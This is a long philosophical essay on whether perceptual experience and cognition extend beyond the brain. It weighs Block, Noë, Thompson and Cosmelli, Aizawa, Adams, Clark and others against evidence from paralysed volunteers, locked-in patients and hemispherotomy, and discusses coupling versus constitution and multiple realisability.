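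The vat would have to supply blood, or something like it, as responsively as a body does. What each region needs depends on what the brain is doing, which no outside operator could predict, so the brain would have to help regulate the supply. For the brain to see, the vat would also have to stimulate every fibre of the optic nerve in step with the brain's commands to move its eyes. Daniel Dennett had pointed out that there are far too many possible movements and results to compute or store. Thompson and Cosmelli concluded that the best solution, and probably the only one, would be to give the brain artificial sense organs that it could control. The vat would then maintain itself and explore its surroundings, as a body does.

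They proposed as a null hypothesis that "any adequately functional 'vat' will be a surrogate body", meaning something organised like a body, whatever it is made of. Anyone who thinks only the brain matters would have to refute this. That would require a brain that kept having experiences with much less than a body around it, and some way to tell that it did.

Thompson and Cosmelli's description of the engineering is persuasive, but Block could accept all of it. He agrees that brains depend causally on bodies, and a brain might need a surrogate body to keep it in the right state without that body being part of the experience. Thompson and Cosmelli also stress that receiving the same inputs would not be enough to keep a brain sensitive to tiny differences in the same state as its embodied twin. This is a good objection to the usual brain-in-a-vat story, but Block's claim is about a brain that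 is in the same state, however it got there.

They answered the chance brain differently, arguing that it could not hold together without glial cells, blood vessels and immune cells, and that even if it could, biology offers no reason to think it would have any experience. They compared it to a stomach outside the body that goes through all its usual internal states but digests nothing. In making this comparison they assume what they need to show, because digestion involves food by definition, while it is in dispute whether experience involves a body.

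### Separating the brain from the body

Susan Hurley, a philosopher who worked with Noë, saw a weakness in such thought experiments. They hold the brain constant and vary everything else, which is possible only if one can "unplug" the brain from one set of surroundings and plug it into another. If brain and body always change together, this can't be done. Hurley (2010), in *Varieties of Externalism*, surveys theories that place part of the mind outside the head.

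Experience might still supervene on the brain in that case. But if the relevant bodily states always accompanied the brain states, experience would also supervene on the two together, so its supervenience on the brain would not show that the brain alone explained it. Hurley held that showing this requires being able to separate the brain states from the bodily states. Block could therefore be right about supervenience even if no purely neural explanation of consciousness is possible.

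Some parts of the body can be separated from the brain more fully than others. People who lose an arm may still feel pain in it. Prinz, whom Thompson and Cosmelli quote, inferred from this and similar evidence that there is little reason to look for experience beyond the skull. He noted that researchers have found no cells outside the brain whose activity varies with experience in the right way.

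Thompson and Cosmelli answered by distinguishing two things to explain. State consciousness is having one experience rather than another, such as seeing a face rather than a house. Creature consciousness is being conscious at all, as people are when awake or dreaming but not under a general anaesthetic. The studies that compare faces with houses use people who are already awake, so activity in a face area explains only which experience they have. Being awake depends on the brainstem and other deep structures, which also regulate the body and exchange signals with it through nerves, hormones and the immune system. The brain's contribution is much harder to separate from the body's in these deep structures than in the visual cortex.

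This raises a difficulty for Block. Thompson and Cosmelli read him as equating the minimal constitutive supervenience base of an experience with its core neural basis. But the base has to guarantee the experience, and Block himself says that the brain's face area would experience nothing if it were in a bottle. The base must therefore include whatever makes the person conscious at all, and it is an open question whether all of that is in the brain.

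This argument gives Noë less support, however. Even if hormones and the regulation of blood chemistry are part of the basis of consciousness, it doesn't follow that a woman's finger movements are part of her feeling that a sponge is soft. Thompson and Cosmelli's account includes loops through the senses and muscles, but their evidence for entanglement is strongest for the processes that keep the body alive.

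### Is only the brain fast enough?

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who introduced Otto and his notebook in 1998, nevertheless doubted that conscious experience extends beyond the head. In *Spreading the Joy?*, Clark concluded that its machinery is probably all inside the head. Thompson and Cosmelli quote his argument that conscious experience may depend on groups of neurons firing together to within a few thousandths of a second, whereas the body filters out such fast changes and passes on only slower ones. If so, movements of the eyes and hands can influence the processes that produce experience but cannot be part of them.

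Thompson and Cosmelli objected that the body isn't the slow part of the system, because light passes through the eye in far less time than the brain takes to build up a coordinated response. That is true of light, but eye movements occur only a few times a second. They also argued that fast brain processes could be a necessary part of perceiving without being the whole of it. This is the better reply, because a process can have both fast and slow parts, as music has both vibrations hundreds of times a second and changes of key. Finally, they pointed out that Clark's argument leaves out creature consciousness, which changes slowly.

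The filter may not be permanent either. Vold argues in *The Parity Argument for Extended Consciousness* that foreseeable technology will undermine the claim that only the brain has enough speed and bandwidth. A fast enough implant connected to an outside device would bypass the slow eyes and hands. Clark's argument would then apply only to human bodies as they are now. That is compatible with his "probably", but it would not show that experience must be in the head.

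### Metaphysics or explanation?

Thompson and Cosmelli thought that Block had misread the enactive view as a metaphysical claim about what experience consists of, when it offers a framework for explaining perception. Their reading is hard to accept given what Noë wrote. He said that, on the usual picture, moving is related to seeing as carrying a camera is related to taking a photograph. He called that relation "nonconstitutive" and rejected it as a model of perceiving. Thompson and Cosmelli also make a metaphysical claim when they conclude that the minimal biological basis of consciousness extends beyond the skull.

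They infer that conclusion from the claim that brain and body are inseparable in explanation, but the inference is weak. The height of the water in a harbour at a given moment depends only on the water in the harbour and the shape of its floor, but nobody could explain the tide without the moon. Likewise, experience might consist in a brain state that nobody could explain without the body. Hurley's point also helps the enactivists, since neuroscientists could not leave the body out of their explanations just because Block's thesis was true. Noë and Thompson (2004) had already criticised the idea that the first task in explaining visual consciousness is to find neural states whose content matches that of experiences. One could accept this criticism and still agree with Block about what experiences consist of.

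Part of the remaining dispute is about the word "perceive". If perceiving a sponge is a relation between a person and a sponge, then her brain alone does not perceive it, and Block need not disagree. He is asking about the experience, which he thinks she could also have in a hallucination. Enactivists refuse to split perceiving into an inner experience and its outer causes, so they disagree with him about what there is to explain.

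They also disagree about whether the chance brain would have experiences. Block says it would, and Thompson and Cosmelli see no reason to think so. The disagreement is metaphysical, and better explanations of ordinary perception would not settle it, because every ordinary perceiver has both a brain and a body.

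## Perception in paralysed bodies and isolated brains, from 2007

A brain that forms by chance from loose particles is only a thought experiment, but real people sometimes see, hear and feel while they cannot move a muscle. Kenneth Aizawa used such people to test Noë's claim that perceiving consists partly in bodily skill. In *Understanding the Embodiment of Perception* (2007), he compared two hypotheses:

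- The exercise of sensorimotor skills is part of what constitutes perceptual experiences.
- The exercise of sensorimotor skills is one of the causes of perceptual experiences.

Aizawa argued that Noë's evidence gave no reason to prefer the first hypothesis and that evidence from paralysis favoured the second. His argument from paralysis comes to this:

1. If exercising sensorimotor skills is part of every perceptual experience, nobody has perceptual experiences without exercising them.
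2. A completely paralysed person does not exercise any sensorimotor skills.
3. Some completely paralysed people have perceptual experiences.
4. So exercising sensorimotor skills is not part of every perceptual experience.

The conclusion is about *every* experience, so exercising a skill might still be part of perceiving in people who can move, as a spring is part of some mousetraps. Step 2 depends on what counts as exercising a skill, and step 3 depends on evidence.

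### Volunteers who cannot move

Anaesthetists often give surgical patients a muscle relaxant, a drug that blocks nerve signals to the voluntary muscles. A large enough dose paralyses all these muscles, including the ones used for breathing, so the patient needs a ventilator. The heart keeps beating and the senses keep working. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* notes that the drug reduces, at most, the signals from the muscles themselves.

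Some anaesthetists used to think that losing these signals made patients less alert. Their "Liverpool technique" relied mainly on deep paralysis and less on the drugs that cause unconsciousness. Experiments on awake volunteers count against this idea. *How Thinking is Not Like Dancing* (2010), a blog post, quotes the findings that Topulos, Lansing and Banzett published in 1993. Under complete blockade, their volunteers answered questions promptly and corrected the experimenter when an answer was misunderstood. They communicated their needs through a questionnaire with many branching points. They also accurately recalled events that took place in the room during their paralysis.

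A paralysed volunteer can answer only with a muscle that the drug has not reached. In the isolated forearm technique, an inflated cuff keeps blood, and therefore the drug, out of one forearm so that the hand can still signal. According to Halder, Juel and colleagues (2026), in *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures*, this works for only about 20 minutes because the arm cannot go without blood for longer.

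In 2015 Peter Schuller and colleagues used this technique with ten volunteers who worked in anaesthesia and answered questions by hand signals. *Awake Total Neuromuscular Blockade as Experienced by Anesthesiologist Volunteers* (Schuller, Voss and Barry, 2024) describes the volunteers' experience. According to the blog post *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1*, which summarises their accounts, the first of two drugs made their bodies feel profoundly heavy, but paralysis from the second was "indistinguishable from lying comfortably at rest". Many were anxious, and one expected to die. Someone resting could get up and the volunteers could not, so if the two states feel alike, being able to move makes no difference to that feeling.

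These studies provide little evidence about vision, which is Noë's main topic. Whitham, Fitzgibbon and colleagues (2011), in *Visual experiences during paralysis*, gave six awake volunteers a drug that paralysed every muscle, including those that move the eyes. Electrodes confirmed that the eyes were not moving. The volunteers could not open their eyes, so the investigators lifted their eyelids with a soft probe. Vision seemed normal to all six. Nobody saw double, and only one person, whose contact lenses had slipped, had blurred vision.

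The volunteers described what they had seen only after the paralysis wore off and they woke from a sedative, so the results depend on their memories. Topulos's volunteers answered at the time, but needed a way to signal. Together, the two experiments make it hard to believe either that paralysed people experience nothing or that they only seem to remember experiences.

### Waking up during surgery

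Aizawa (2010), in *Consciousness*, also cited patients who had become aware during general anaesthesia while a muscle relaxant kept them from moving. One of his sources, a study by Rolf Sandin and colleagues (2000), followed patients prospectively. In 2004, Peter Sebel and colleagues studied how often such awareness occurs at several American hospitals. Halder and colleagues put the proportion of patients who remember being aware at about 1 in 900.

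The Royal College of Anaesthetists examined reports of patients being aware during general anaesthesia in the United Kingdom. Anaesthetists there used muscle relaxants in 46% of general anaesthetics, but they had given one in 107 of the 110 cases that the college judged certain or probable. This is probably because relaxants prevent the movement that would otherwise alert the anaesthetist to increase the dose, not because they wake patients up.

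Some of these patients clearly felt what was happening to them. A physician whose anaesthetic supply failed during her own operation remembered feeling "the cool iodine being sponged onto my abdomen". HospiMedica's *Neuromuscular blockade masks anesthetic awareness* reports that patients in a British study described choking, pain and paralysis, but also hallucinations, so not everything they remembered was perception. Three quarters of the episodes lasted less than five minutes. Surgical patients usually have their eyes closed, so this evidence mostly concerns touch, pain and hearing.

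Interviews after surgery miss many cases of awareness under anaesthesia. *Are we really unconscious in “unconscious” states?* cites an estimate that up to about 44% of anaesthetised patients respond to commands, such as to squeeze a hand, when the isolated forearm technique lets them move. Most do not remember responding, so a patient's failure to recall an experience is poor evidence that there was none.

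### Locked-in patients

Volunteers and surgical patients are paralysed for minutes or hours, but people with locked-in syndrome, usually caused by brainstem damage, may stay paralysed for years while their minds remain largely intact. Most can still blink or move their eyes up and down, and they use these movements as a code to communicate. This makes their experience easy to establish, but they are weaker counterexamples because someone who can move her eyes still has part of the skill of looking.

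Patients with total locked-in syndrome cannot move even their eyes. In 2009 Caroline Schnakers and colleagues reported detecting consciousness in one such patient from the brain's electrical responses during a task that required active participation. An intelligible response to instructions is good evidence that someone hears and understands them, but it reveals much less about what the patient's experience is like than a volunteer's description does.

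Noë's defence is that most paralysed people can still move their eyes and head, but people under complete neuromuscular blockade or with total locked-in syndrome cannot. Aizawa remarked that Noë had confused quadriplegia with paralysis in general.

### Fading images and restored sight

Two kinds of evidence seem to favour Noë. One is that images fixed to one place on the retina fade. Prinz attributed this to a merely causal influence of eye movements. The paralysed volunteers add something to Prinz's answer, because their eyes were not moving, yet five noticed no fading and the sixth noticed only some.

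Whitham and colleagues suggest that small movements the volunteers did not make kept the images on their retinas changing. Nobody had clamped the volunteers' heads, so the ventilator may have moved them slightly, and the volunteers were looking at people's faces and a light in someone's hand, which cannot have been completely still. If they are right, vision needs some change on the retina, but the change need not come from the volunteer's exercise of a skill. It could come from a tremor in an investigator's hand. The researchers did not measure these small movements, so their explanation remains a conjecture.

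The other evidence comes from people who gain their sight late, after cataract surgery. Noë considered them experientially blind because they have not yet learnt how their visual input changes as they move. Aizawa objected that the patients have some visual experience and so are not blind. He interpreted the cases as straightforward sensory deficits and argued that the causal hypothesis explains the patients' difficulties equally well. Adams and Aizawa noted that congenital cataracts leave abnormalities in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. If so, the patients lack normal visual processing as well as the skill Noë described, and nobody can tell which causes their difficulties.

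Keefer (2009), in *Defending Noe's Enactive Theory of Perception*, answered the first objection by arguing that Noë never meant that the patients experience nothing. On this reading, skill is one constituent of experience among several, so without it experience becomes disorganised but does not disappear. The reading is fair, and many things survive the loss of a part. But it also means that skill is a necessary part only of orderly visual experiences.

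Keefer's answer to the charge of sensory deficit is less convincing. He stressed that the light-sensitive cells in the patients' eyes work normally, but seeing also requires a working visual cortex. In *Experiential blindness revisited* (2010), the philosopher Nivedita Gangopadhyay conceded that Aizawa had exposed limitations in Noë's theory, but held that a robust claim of interdependence between perception and action survived his objections. That claim is weaker than the hypothesis Aizawa set out to test, since two things can depend on each other without either being part of the other.

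The evidence from muscle relaxants is easier to interpret than the evidence from cataracts, because a relaxant acts on the link between nerve and muscle and leaves the visual system as it was, while years of blindness alter the visual system and any skills that depend on it.

### Having a skill without moving

Noë's simplest defence is to deny that perceiving requires movement. In a 2007 paper that Aizawa quotes, he wrote that neither he nor O'Regan thought action was necessary for experience to occur. They had argued, he said, that the quality of experience depends on implicit knowledge of the sensory effects of movement, "whether or not one actually moves". O'Regan had argued that someone could be engaged in a skill without doing anything at that moment, as long as she had access to what would happen if she moved, just as an explorer is still an explorer while he sleeps in his tent.

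Aizawa thinks that other passages in Noë's work imply that perception requires movement. Noë did write that perception is not a process in the brain but "skillful activity on the part of the animal as a whole". Anthony Morse suggested to Aizawa that Noë had meant only the weaker view, that perceivers must *possess* the skill. Aizawa disagreed, but accepted that Noë had argued most extensively for the weaker view.

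Noë also likened sensorimotor knowledge to knowing how to dance. The blog post that quotes Topulos's findings includes the objection that paralysed people can think but cannot dance. But a paralysed dancer, like the violinist who has lost an arm, arguably keeps the skill. Keefer makes the same point about perception, arguing that someone who became paralysed today would keep the practical knowledge she had acquired by moving around. On his account, she needs only to have been able to explore her surroundings in the past.

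The volunteers' experiences support the idea that they kept and used such knowledge. In the light, Whitham and colleagues asked them to look at investigators standing to their left and right. Their eyes did not move, but four of the six saw the face they were trying to look at as clearly as if looking straight at it. This clarity seems to have been an illusion, since one volunteer who reported it could read only a few words in the centre of a printed sentence. The researchers suspect that attention and memories of familiar faces supplied the detail.

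In the dark, the investigators held a small light in front of the volunteers' eyes. When the volunteers tried to look away from it or towards people they remembered standing nearby, four saw the light move in the direction they were trying to look. Three could make it move at will and used it to draw circles, triangles and a spiral.

Sensorimotor rules explain this well. When a person looks to the left, a stationary light ends up on the right of her field of view. If it stays in the centre, it must have moved left along with her gaze. A volunteer who tries to look left and still sees the light in the centre should therefore see it as having moved left. Whitham and colleagues acknowledged that one could explain the result in O'Regan and Noë's terms, as volunteers exercising their skill at looking even though their eyes did not move. They preferred the explanation that a copy of the command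 to the eye muscles goes directly to the brain's visual processes.

*Conscious Action/Zombie Action* describes another experiment, in which Simon Gandevia and colleagues paralysed themselves and then tried to move their limbs. They felt great effort, as if trying to move something immensely heavy. When they tried to bend their fingers, they felt them straighten slightly.

So step 2 of Aizawa's argument depends on whether trying to look counts as exercising a skill. If it does, paralysed people can exercise sensorimotor skills, and his argument fails. But then the exercise consists of commands and expectations in the brain, which are among the experience's informational constituents, and bodily movement need not be part of perceiving. Block could accept this version of the theory. Someone who says the exercise must involve the muscles has to explain why the volunteers could see.

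Keefer anticipated that neuroscientists might identify a part of the brain that performs every function he attributes to sensorimotor knowledge. He replied that it could do so only because the perceiver had once moved around. On this view, past movement is a condition of having the skill, but not part of the experience. Similarly, a scar is a scar only because there was once a wound, but the wound is not part of the scar.

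The weaker view has another problem, unrelated to paralysis. A U and a G may look alike from 20 feet away but different from closer up. Aizawa argued that if knowledge of how appearances change with movement determines how things look, the two letters should look different even from 20 feet. Morse replied that viewers also know that the letters look alike from that distance. Aizawa answered with a black rectangle that touches a white disc with a piece missing, so that the disc appears to continue behind the rectangle. A viewer may know how an incomplete disc looks from where she stands, so by Morse's reasoning she should see an incomplete disc, but she sees a whole one. The letter example works only if the viewer knows which letter is which, because otherwise she would have the same expectations about both.

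### A body that does not need to move

Kyselo and Di Paolo (2015), in *Locked-in syndrome*, thought that locked-in patients posed a problem for theories of embodied cognition, which had not made clear what they meant by "embodied". They argued that the sensorimotor theory either cannot account for these patients' minds or gives the body a role only in their history. Keefer's defence takes the second option.

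They preferred the enactive view that a body is a self-maintaining system and that cognition is "sense-making", the activity by which a living thing relates to its surroundings in terms of what matters to it. On this view, being embodied means having forms of agency that paralysis does not remove. A locked-in patient still digests food, regulates her temperature and cares about what happens to her.

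This explains why paralysis is no counterexample to their view, but paralysis doesn't support it either, since someone who believes that only the brain matters also expects locked-in patients to be conscious. Choosing between the two views would require a case in which the brain worked normally but the body's regulation of itself did not. That case would be very like the brain in a vat, which Thompson and Cosmelli thought would need a surrogate body.

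In *Is perceiving bodily action?* (2019), Aizawa argued against the bolder claim that perceiving *is* bodily action. He held that research on eye movements does not support this claim and that enactivists had not fully appreciated how strongly the evidence from paralysis, in both neuromuscular blockade and total locked-in syndrome, counts against it. His case is convincing against anyone who identifies perceiving with moving the body. Kyselo and Di Paolo do not, so the remaining question between them and Aizawa is whether forms of agency that need no muscles are part of perceiving or only keep a perceiver alive.

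### Cortex cut off from the body

Paralysis blocks signals from the brain to the muscles but leaves most incoming signals intact. Some operations for severe epilepsy block both kinds. In a hemispherotomy, surgeons disconnect most or all of one cerebral hemisphere from the rest of the brain but leave it in the skull with a blood supply. The patient can still talk and walk using the other hemisphere. The disconnected hemisphere receives nothing from the senses and controls no muscles, so if it had experiences, nobody could learn of them from what the patient said or did.

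Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, found that the disconnected cortex produced slow, sleep-like electrical waves while the patients were awake. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, used brain scans, including measurements of blood flow, and concluded that the isolated hemisphere had a lower level of consciousness.

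Both studies infer consciousness from measurements of the brain, and recordings from paralysed volunteers show how such inferences can go wrong. Halder and colleagues analysed electrical recordings from six people who were awake, then awake but paralysed, then paralysed and deeply sedated. They trained a computer program to distinguish ordinary wakefulness from sedation, then tested it on the recordings of awake paralysis. The program classified none of these as showing awareness when it used a common measure of how varied the signal is, but it classified 93% correctly when it used the strength of alpha waves (about 8 to 13 cycles per second).

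The failures probably happened because many scalp recordings of "brain activity" include electrical activity from muscles. This is less of a problem for slow waves, because muscle activity mainly contaminates much higher frequencies, and the recordings from paralysed and unparalysed people were very similar below 15 cycles per second. The sleep-like waves are therefore reasonable evidence that the isolated hemisphere is not conscious, but not proof, because people sometimes report dreams when woken from deep sleep.

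If the isolated hemisphere is unconscious, an enactivist may say that this is what one would expect of cortex that no longer takes part in the life of an organism. But the operation also cuts the hemisphere off from the brainstem and other deep brain structures that keep people awake. Block, who considers activity in the upper brainstem a good candidate for a constituent of consciousness, would therefore expect the same result. The studies show at most that the cortex needs something else to be conscious, which could be another part of the brain.

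If the hemisphere instead turned out to be conscious, that would show that consciousness can continue without present input from the senses or output to the muscles. It would not show that consciousness can continue without a living body. The operation severs nerve connections, but the patient's heart still supplies the hemisphere with blood and hormones, so the chemical exchange with the body continues. For the same reason, such a case would not test Thompson and Cosmelli's hypothesis about surrogate bodies.

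The evidence from paralysis is more decisive. The volunteers could see while unable to move, so perceptual experience requires neither movement nor the present ability to move. Past movement may still be necessary, since all the volunteers had spent decades looking around before they were paralysed. Nobody has studied perception in a person who has never been able to move even her eyes. Retained skill may be necessary too, and the moving light suggests that it shapes what paralysed people see, though this skill could lie entirely in the brain. The body's regulation of itself could still be a constituent of experience, because the relaxants, locked-in syndrome and the surgeons' cuts all leave the brain in a body that keeps it alive.

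## Coupling, constitution and multiply realised minds, from 2008

Aizawa's argument from paralysis was about perception. In 2008, he and the philosopher Fred Adams developed a similar complaint at book length against theories of thinking and remembering that place parts of the mind outside the body, in notebooks and on computer screens. Their main target was the extended mind, which Clark and Chalmers had proposed ten years earlier.

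Clark and Chalmers (1998) began *The extended mind* with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape in her imagination, which takes about a second, or press a button that rotates it on the screen in about 0.3 seconds. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio had found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not only to put it in place. Clark and Chalmers then imagined a future player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. They considered the implant's work part of her thinking. The computer does the same work when she presses the button, and they saw no reason to classify it differently just because it happens outside her skull.

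According to the parity principle, if a process outside someone's head would count as part of her thinking had it happened inside, then it is part of her thinking.

Clark and Chalmers applied the same idea to belief with the example of Otto and his notebook. Otto and a woman called Inga both hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto looks up the address in his notebook and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, and Clark and Chalmers held that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook. They thought that saying he believed only that the notebook contained the address was as needlessly complicated as explaining everything Inga does by her beliefs about her memory. Menary (2010), in *The Extended Mind*, a collection of essays on the subject, finds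 the comparison less close, because people do not normally have to remember that they remember something.

Clark and Chalmers counted a written record as a belief only under certain conditions, which Otto's notebook meets. He always has it with him, rarely acts without consulting it, easily finds the information he needs in it, trusts that information, and wrote it down because he once accepted it. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether to insist on the last condition.

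### The coupling-constitution fallacy

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke that a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. They accuse Clark and others of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is to conclude that something is part of a person's thinking because it interacts closely with her. Nerve cells release a chemical that makes a muscle contract, for instance, but the release is not part of the contraction.

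Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind* that he had never claimed that pencils think. A single neuron in a monkey's visual cortex does not think either, but it belongs to a system that does. He had used coupling to explain how a notebook could become part of such a system. Menary makes the same point with an artificial neural network, in which a layer of input units sends signals to a hidden layer. The connection makes both layers part of the network without making the input units part of the hidden layer.

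The muscle example can be read in the same way. The release of the chemical is not part of the contraction, but both are parts of bending a finger. So the example shows that coupling two things does not make one part of the other, but Clark only needed to claim that Otto and his notebook together make up a system that remembers. Coupling alone does not establish that either, since a cyclist and her bicycle are closely coupled and nobody takes the bicycle to be part of her mind. Clark's argument therefore depends on how closely the notebook's role matches that of memory.

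The philosophers Don Ross and James Ladyman rejected the distinction between causing and constituting, on which the charge relies. Menary reports their view that mature sciences such as physics and economics have no use for it. They thought philosophers get it from picturing the world as a set of containers with smaller objects inside. Water does not fit this picture, because its molecules continually join into short-lived clusters and separate again, and its wetness emerges from this activity.

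In the blog post *This makes no sense in physical theory?*, Aizawa (2010) quotes Ross and Ladyman's objection to an example that he and Adams had used. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room warms or cools, and controls the air conditioning, but its expansion does not extend into the room. Ross and Ladyman objected that nobody could translate "the expansion occurs inside the strip" into the terms of physics. Aizawa answered that the strip expands when it gets warmer but the room does not, and that any translation rules that cannot express this need checking.

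He is surely right about the strip. Economists also distinguish parts from causes. Consumer spending is part of a country's gross domestic product, while a cut in interest rates may raise GDP but is not part of it. The example of water shows only that the parts of a thing can keep rearranging themselves, since hydrogen and oxygen are still parts of water.

### A mark of the cognitive

Adams and Aizawa think that whether something is part of a cognitive process depends on its own nature and not on what it interacts with. They therefore want a "mark of the cognitive", a feature that distinguishes cognitive processes from others, and concede that psychology has no well-established one. They propose that a cognitive process must involve underived content and must work in the distinctive ways that psychologists have found in human brains.

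A stop sign has derived content because it gets its meaning from social convention. A thought about a tree has underived content because some natural relation, perhaps a causal one, makes it about trees without any convention. The ink in Otto's notebook has only derived content.

Clark offered a counterexample. Someone solving a logic problem may picture two overlapping circles, and by convention the overlap stands for the things that belong to both sets. Adams and Aizawa answered that the convention settles what circles on paper mean. It may also explain how people came to picture them, just as nobody would picture cars if nobody had invented them, but it does not follow that the mental image gets its content by convention. To set up a convention, people must be able to pick out the thing that will carry the meaning, and people cannot pick out a pattern of firing in someone's brain and agree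 on what it will mean.

This is a reasonable defence of underived content, but the condition does not exclude Otto. Adams and Aizawa require only that a cognitive process involve some underived content, not that every part of it have such content. Otto's notebook has none by itself, but looking up the address also involves his brain, which has plenty. Menary raises a different doubt in *The holy grail of cognitivism* (2010). Adams and Aizawa had conceded that derived and underived representations differ only in how they come to have their content, not in the content itself, and he infers that this difference is unimportant for cognition.

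The requirement about how the process works is a stronger reason to exclude Otto. Adams and Aizawa point out that brains, DVD players and digital cameras all process information, but in different ways, which is why people can recognise faces but cannot play DVDs. Because tools can be made of anything and work in any number of ways, a science of brains together with their tools would have to cover an open-ended mixture of processes, and they doubt it would find any regularities. They accept that cognition could extend beyond the brain, and claim only that in fact it doesn't.

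Adams and Aizawa's positive claim is therefore empirical, and accusing their opponents of a fallacy is not evidence for it. If coupling does not entail constitution, an argument from coupling to constitution fails, but its conclusion may still be true. The fact that the notebook is coupled to Otto also does not rule out that it is part of his cognition, because constituents are normally coupled to one another too. Forlè (2015), in *On the boundaries of cognition*, concluded that Adams and Aizawa's main argument neither shows that cognition is confined to the brain nor defeats the alternative.

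### Necessary for the kind, or part of the case

Multiple realisability weakens the objection in a different way. The paralysed volunteers showed that movement is not necessary for seeing, but this implies that movement is never part of seeing only if seeing has just one kind of realiser. If it has several, movement might be part of seeing when a woman looks around her kitchen but not when she lies paralysed.

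Adams and Aizawa had argued that a higher-level process as distinctive as cognition probably has an equally distinctive realiser, and that neurons are the only candidate. Wheeler (2010, *In Defense of Extended Functionalism*) answered with an example unrelated to the mind. The enzymes that break down alcohol in vertebrates and in fruit flies do the same job but have different structures and use different chemical reactions.

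The human enzyme contains a zinc atom that binds the alcohol, while the fruit fly's enzyme works without any metal. Zinc is therefore not necessary for breaking down alcohol, but it is still part of the process in a human liver, because the binding of alcohol to zinc is one of the steps. The comparison with the fly doesn't show that zinc is a part, since flies also break down alcohol without a human gut, and the gut only delivers the alcohol. Biochemists learnt what zinc does by studying the enzyme that contains it.

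So a thing's absence from a process in one case does not show that it is no part of the process in another. The volunteers are still a harder case for Noë than the fly is for a biochemist, because the fly has a different enzyme, whereas the volunteers had the same brains as a few minutes earlier and reported seeing much as usual. If the drug removed part of their seeing, the rest must have been able to work without it.

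Something can be part of a process even if the process can also happen without it. Some hybrid cars use a petrol engine and an electric motor together, and can also run on the motor alone. When both are running, burning petrol is still part of what drives the car. But mechanics have independent evidence for this, because they can trace the force from the engine to the wheels, and the engine can also drive the car by itself. The second kind of evidence is missing for eye movements, because nobody has ever seen anything by means of eye movements alone.

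The car example also shows a problem with Block's method of finding what constitutes an experience. He starts with a condition that guarantees the experience and removes everything inessential. Applied to the car, this method leaves either the motor or the engine, depending on which is removed first. If an experience can have several realisers, there may likewise be no single minimal condition for it. To show that movement is part of one of those realisers, Noë would need a case in which movement made up for a missing brain process.

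Something similar happens in tasks that involve memory. In *Pressing the Flesh*, Clark (2008) describes an experiment in which Dana Ballard and colleagues asked people to copy a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen. The participants looked back at the pattern surprisingly often, for example before and after picking up a block. When a program changed a block's colour while they were looking elsewhere, they usually did not notice. They seemed to take in only the colour or the position of the next block at each glance. When the researchers changed the demands of the task, the participants changed how much they looked and how much they remembered.

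Looking can therefore replace some remembering, which is a better reason to count it as part of the task than the fact that it influences the result. A critic can still say that each glance only supplies the brain with information. The experiment is also about solving a problem, whereas Block asks what an experience consists of.

This defence makes constitutive claims harder to test. One person who sees while paralysed is enough to refute the claim that movement is part of every case of seeing. But no number of such people could refute the weaker claim that movement is part of seeing when people move, because its defenders can attribute each case to another realiser. They therefore need some evidence from cases in which people do move, and philosophers have disputed since 2012 whether any experiment could supply it.

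### Does it matter which body?

Multiple realisability also divides the philosophers who rely on it. In 2008 Clark distinguished two ideas that people who wrote about the embodied mind had often run together:

- *Extended functionalism*: a mind depends on a functional organisation, which the body and things around it can help to realise.
- *The constitutive contribution claim*: specific details of the human body, or of how people act with it, help to make some mental states what they are.

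Extended functionalism holds that a notebook can be part of remembering because it does not matter what memory is made of. By the same reasoning, it does not matter what a body is made of or what shape it is. Clark imagined an accountant called Ada who works through long columns of figures by jotting down intermediate results and looking back at them. He also imagined a snake-like creature that lies on a kind of touch screen and makes symbols appear by wriggling. If the creature goes through the same steps as Ada, an extended functionalist should say that it thinks in the same way. If human thought requires a human body, the creature does not think as Ada does, and the more human thought depends on a particular kind of body, the fewer physical systems can realise a human kind of mind.

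As Clark reports, Shapiro argued in 2004 that people judge distance partly by moving their heads, since nearer things then seem to move more. He regarded these movements as part of visual processing, and concluded that a creature without a human body would not have human vision. This conclusion fits his doubts about multiple realisability, which he had first raised using the example of corkscrews.

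It also makes the evidence from paralysis harder for him to explain than for Clark. An extended functionalist can say that a paralysed person's seeing has a different realiser, but someone who holds that human vision is incomplete without the body's movements has to explain why the volunteers noticed so little missing from their vision.

Clark mostly sided with functionalism. He thought the case that the body partly constitutes experience was strongest for the experience of space. It is hard to imagine hearing a sound as coming from the left while having no idea which way to turn or point towards it. But this ties the experience to a readiness to act, which a paralysed person can have, and not to any particular kind of limb. He ended by speculating that a body is whatever plays a certain role in a functional organisation. On that view the body is essential, but it could be very unlike a human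 one.

### How alike must two memories be?

Robert Rupert objected to extended memory, arguing that functionalists should not define memory so loosely that it includes notebooks. In experiments, people remember pairs of words better if they make up their own connections between them, which psychologists call the generation effect. A notebook in which someone else has written the connections would not produce this effect. Some other notebooks might, but Rupert considered this an accident of how people used them. He concluded that notebooks and human memory belong to different kinds.

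Wheeler replied by imagining a woman who stores and retrieves information well but does not show the generation effect. Psychologists would still say that she had a memory. So the effect is not necessary for memory, and lacking it does not disqualify Otto's notebook. On Wheeler's reading, the parity principle requires internal and external processes to meet the same standard, one that does not mention location. It does not require external processes to resemble the ones in human heads.

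Mark Rowlands, whom Wheeler discusses, thought this led to a stalemate, because each side assumes the version of functionalism that suits it. Wheeler thinks the case of the imaginary woman breaks the stalemate, because psychologists would study her as an example of one form of memory, so the broad notion already helps to organise their research.

The notion does organise research, but a notion can do that without supporting many predictions. Block's view that kinds are relative and graded seems to fit this dispute better than either side's answer. Memory in the broad sense is a good kind for predicting that Otto and Inga will both walk to 53rd Street, but a poor one for predicting what they will forget, because the entries in Otto's notebook do not fade as Inga's memories do.

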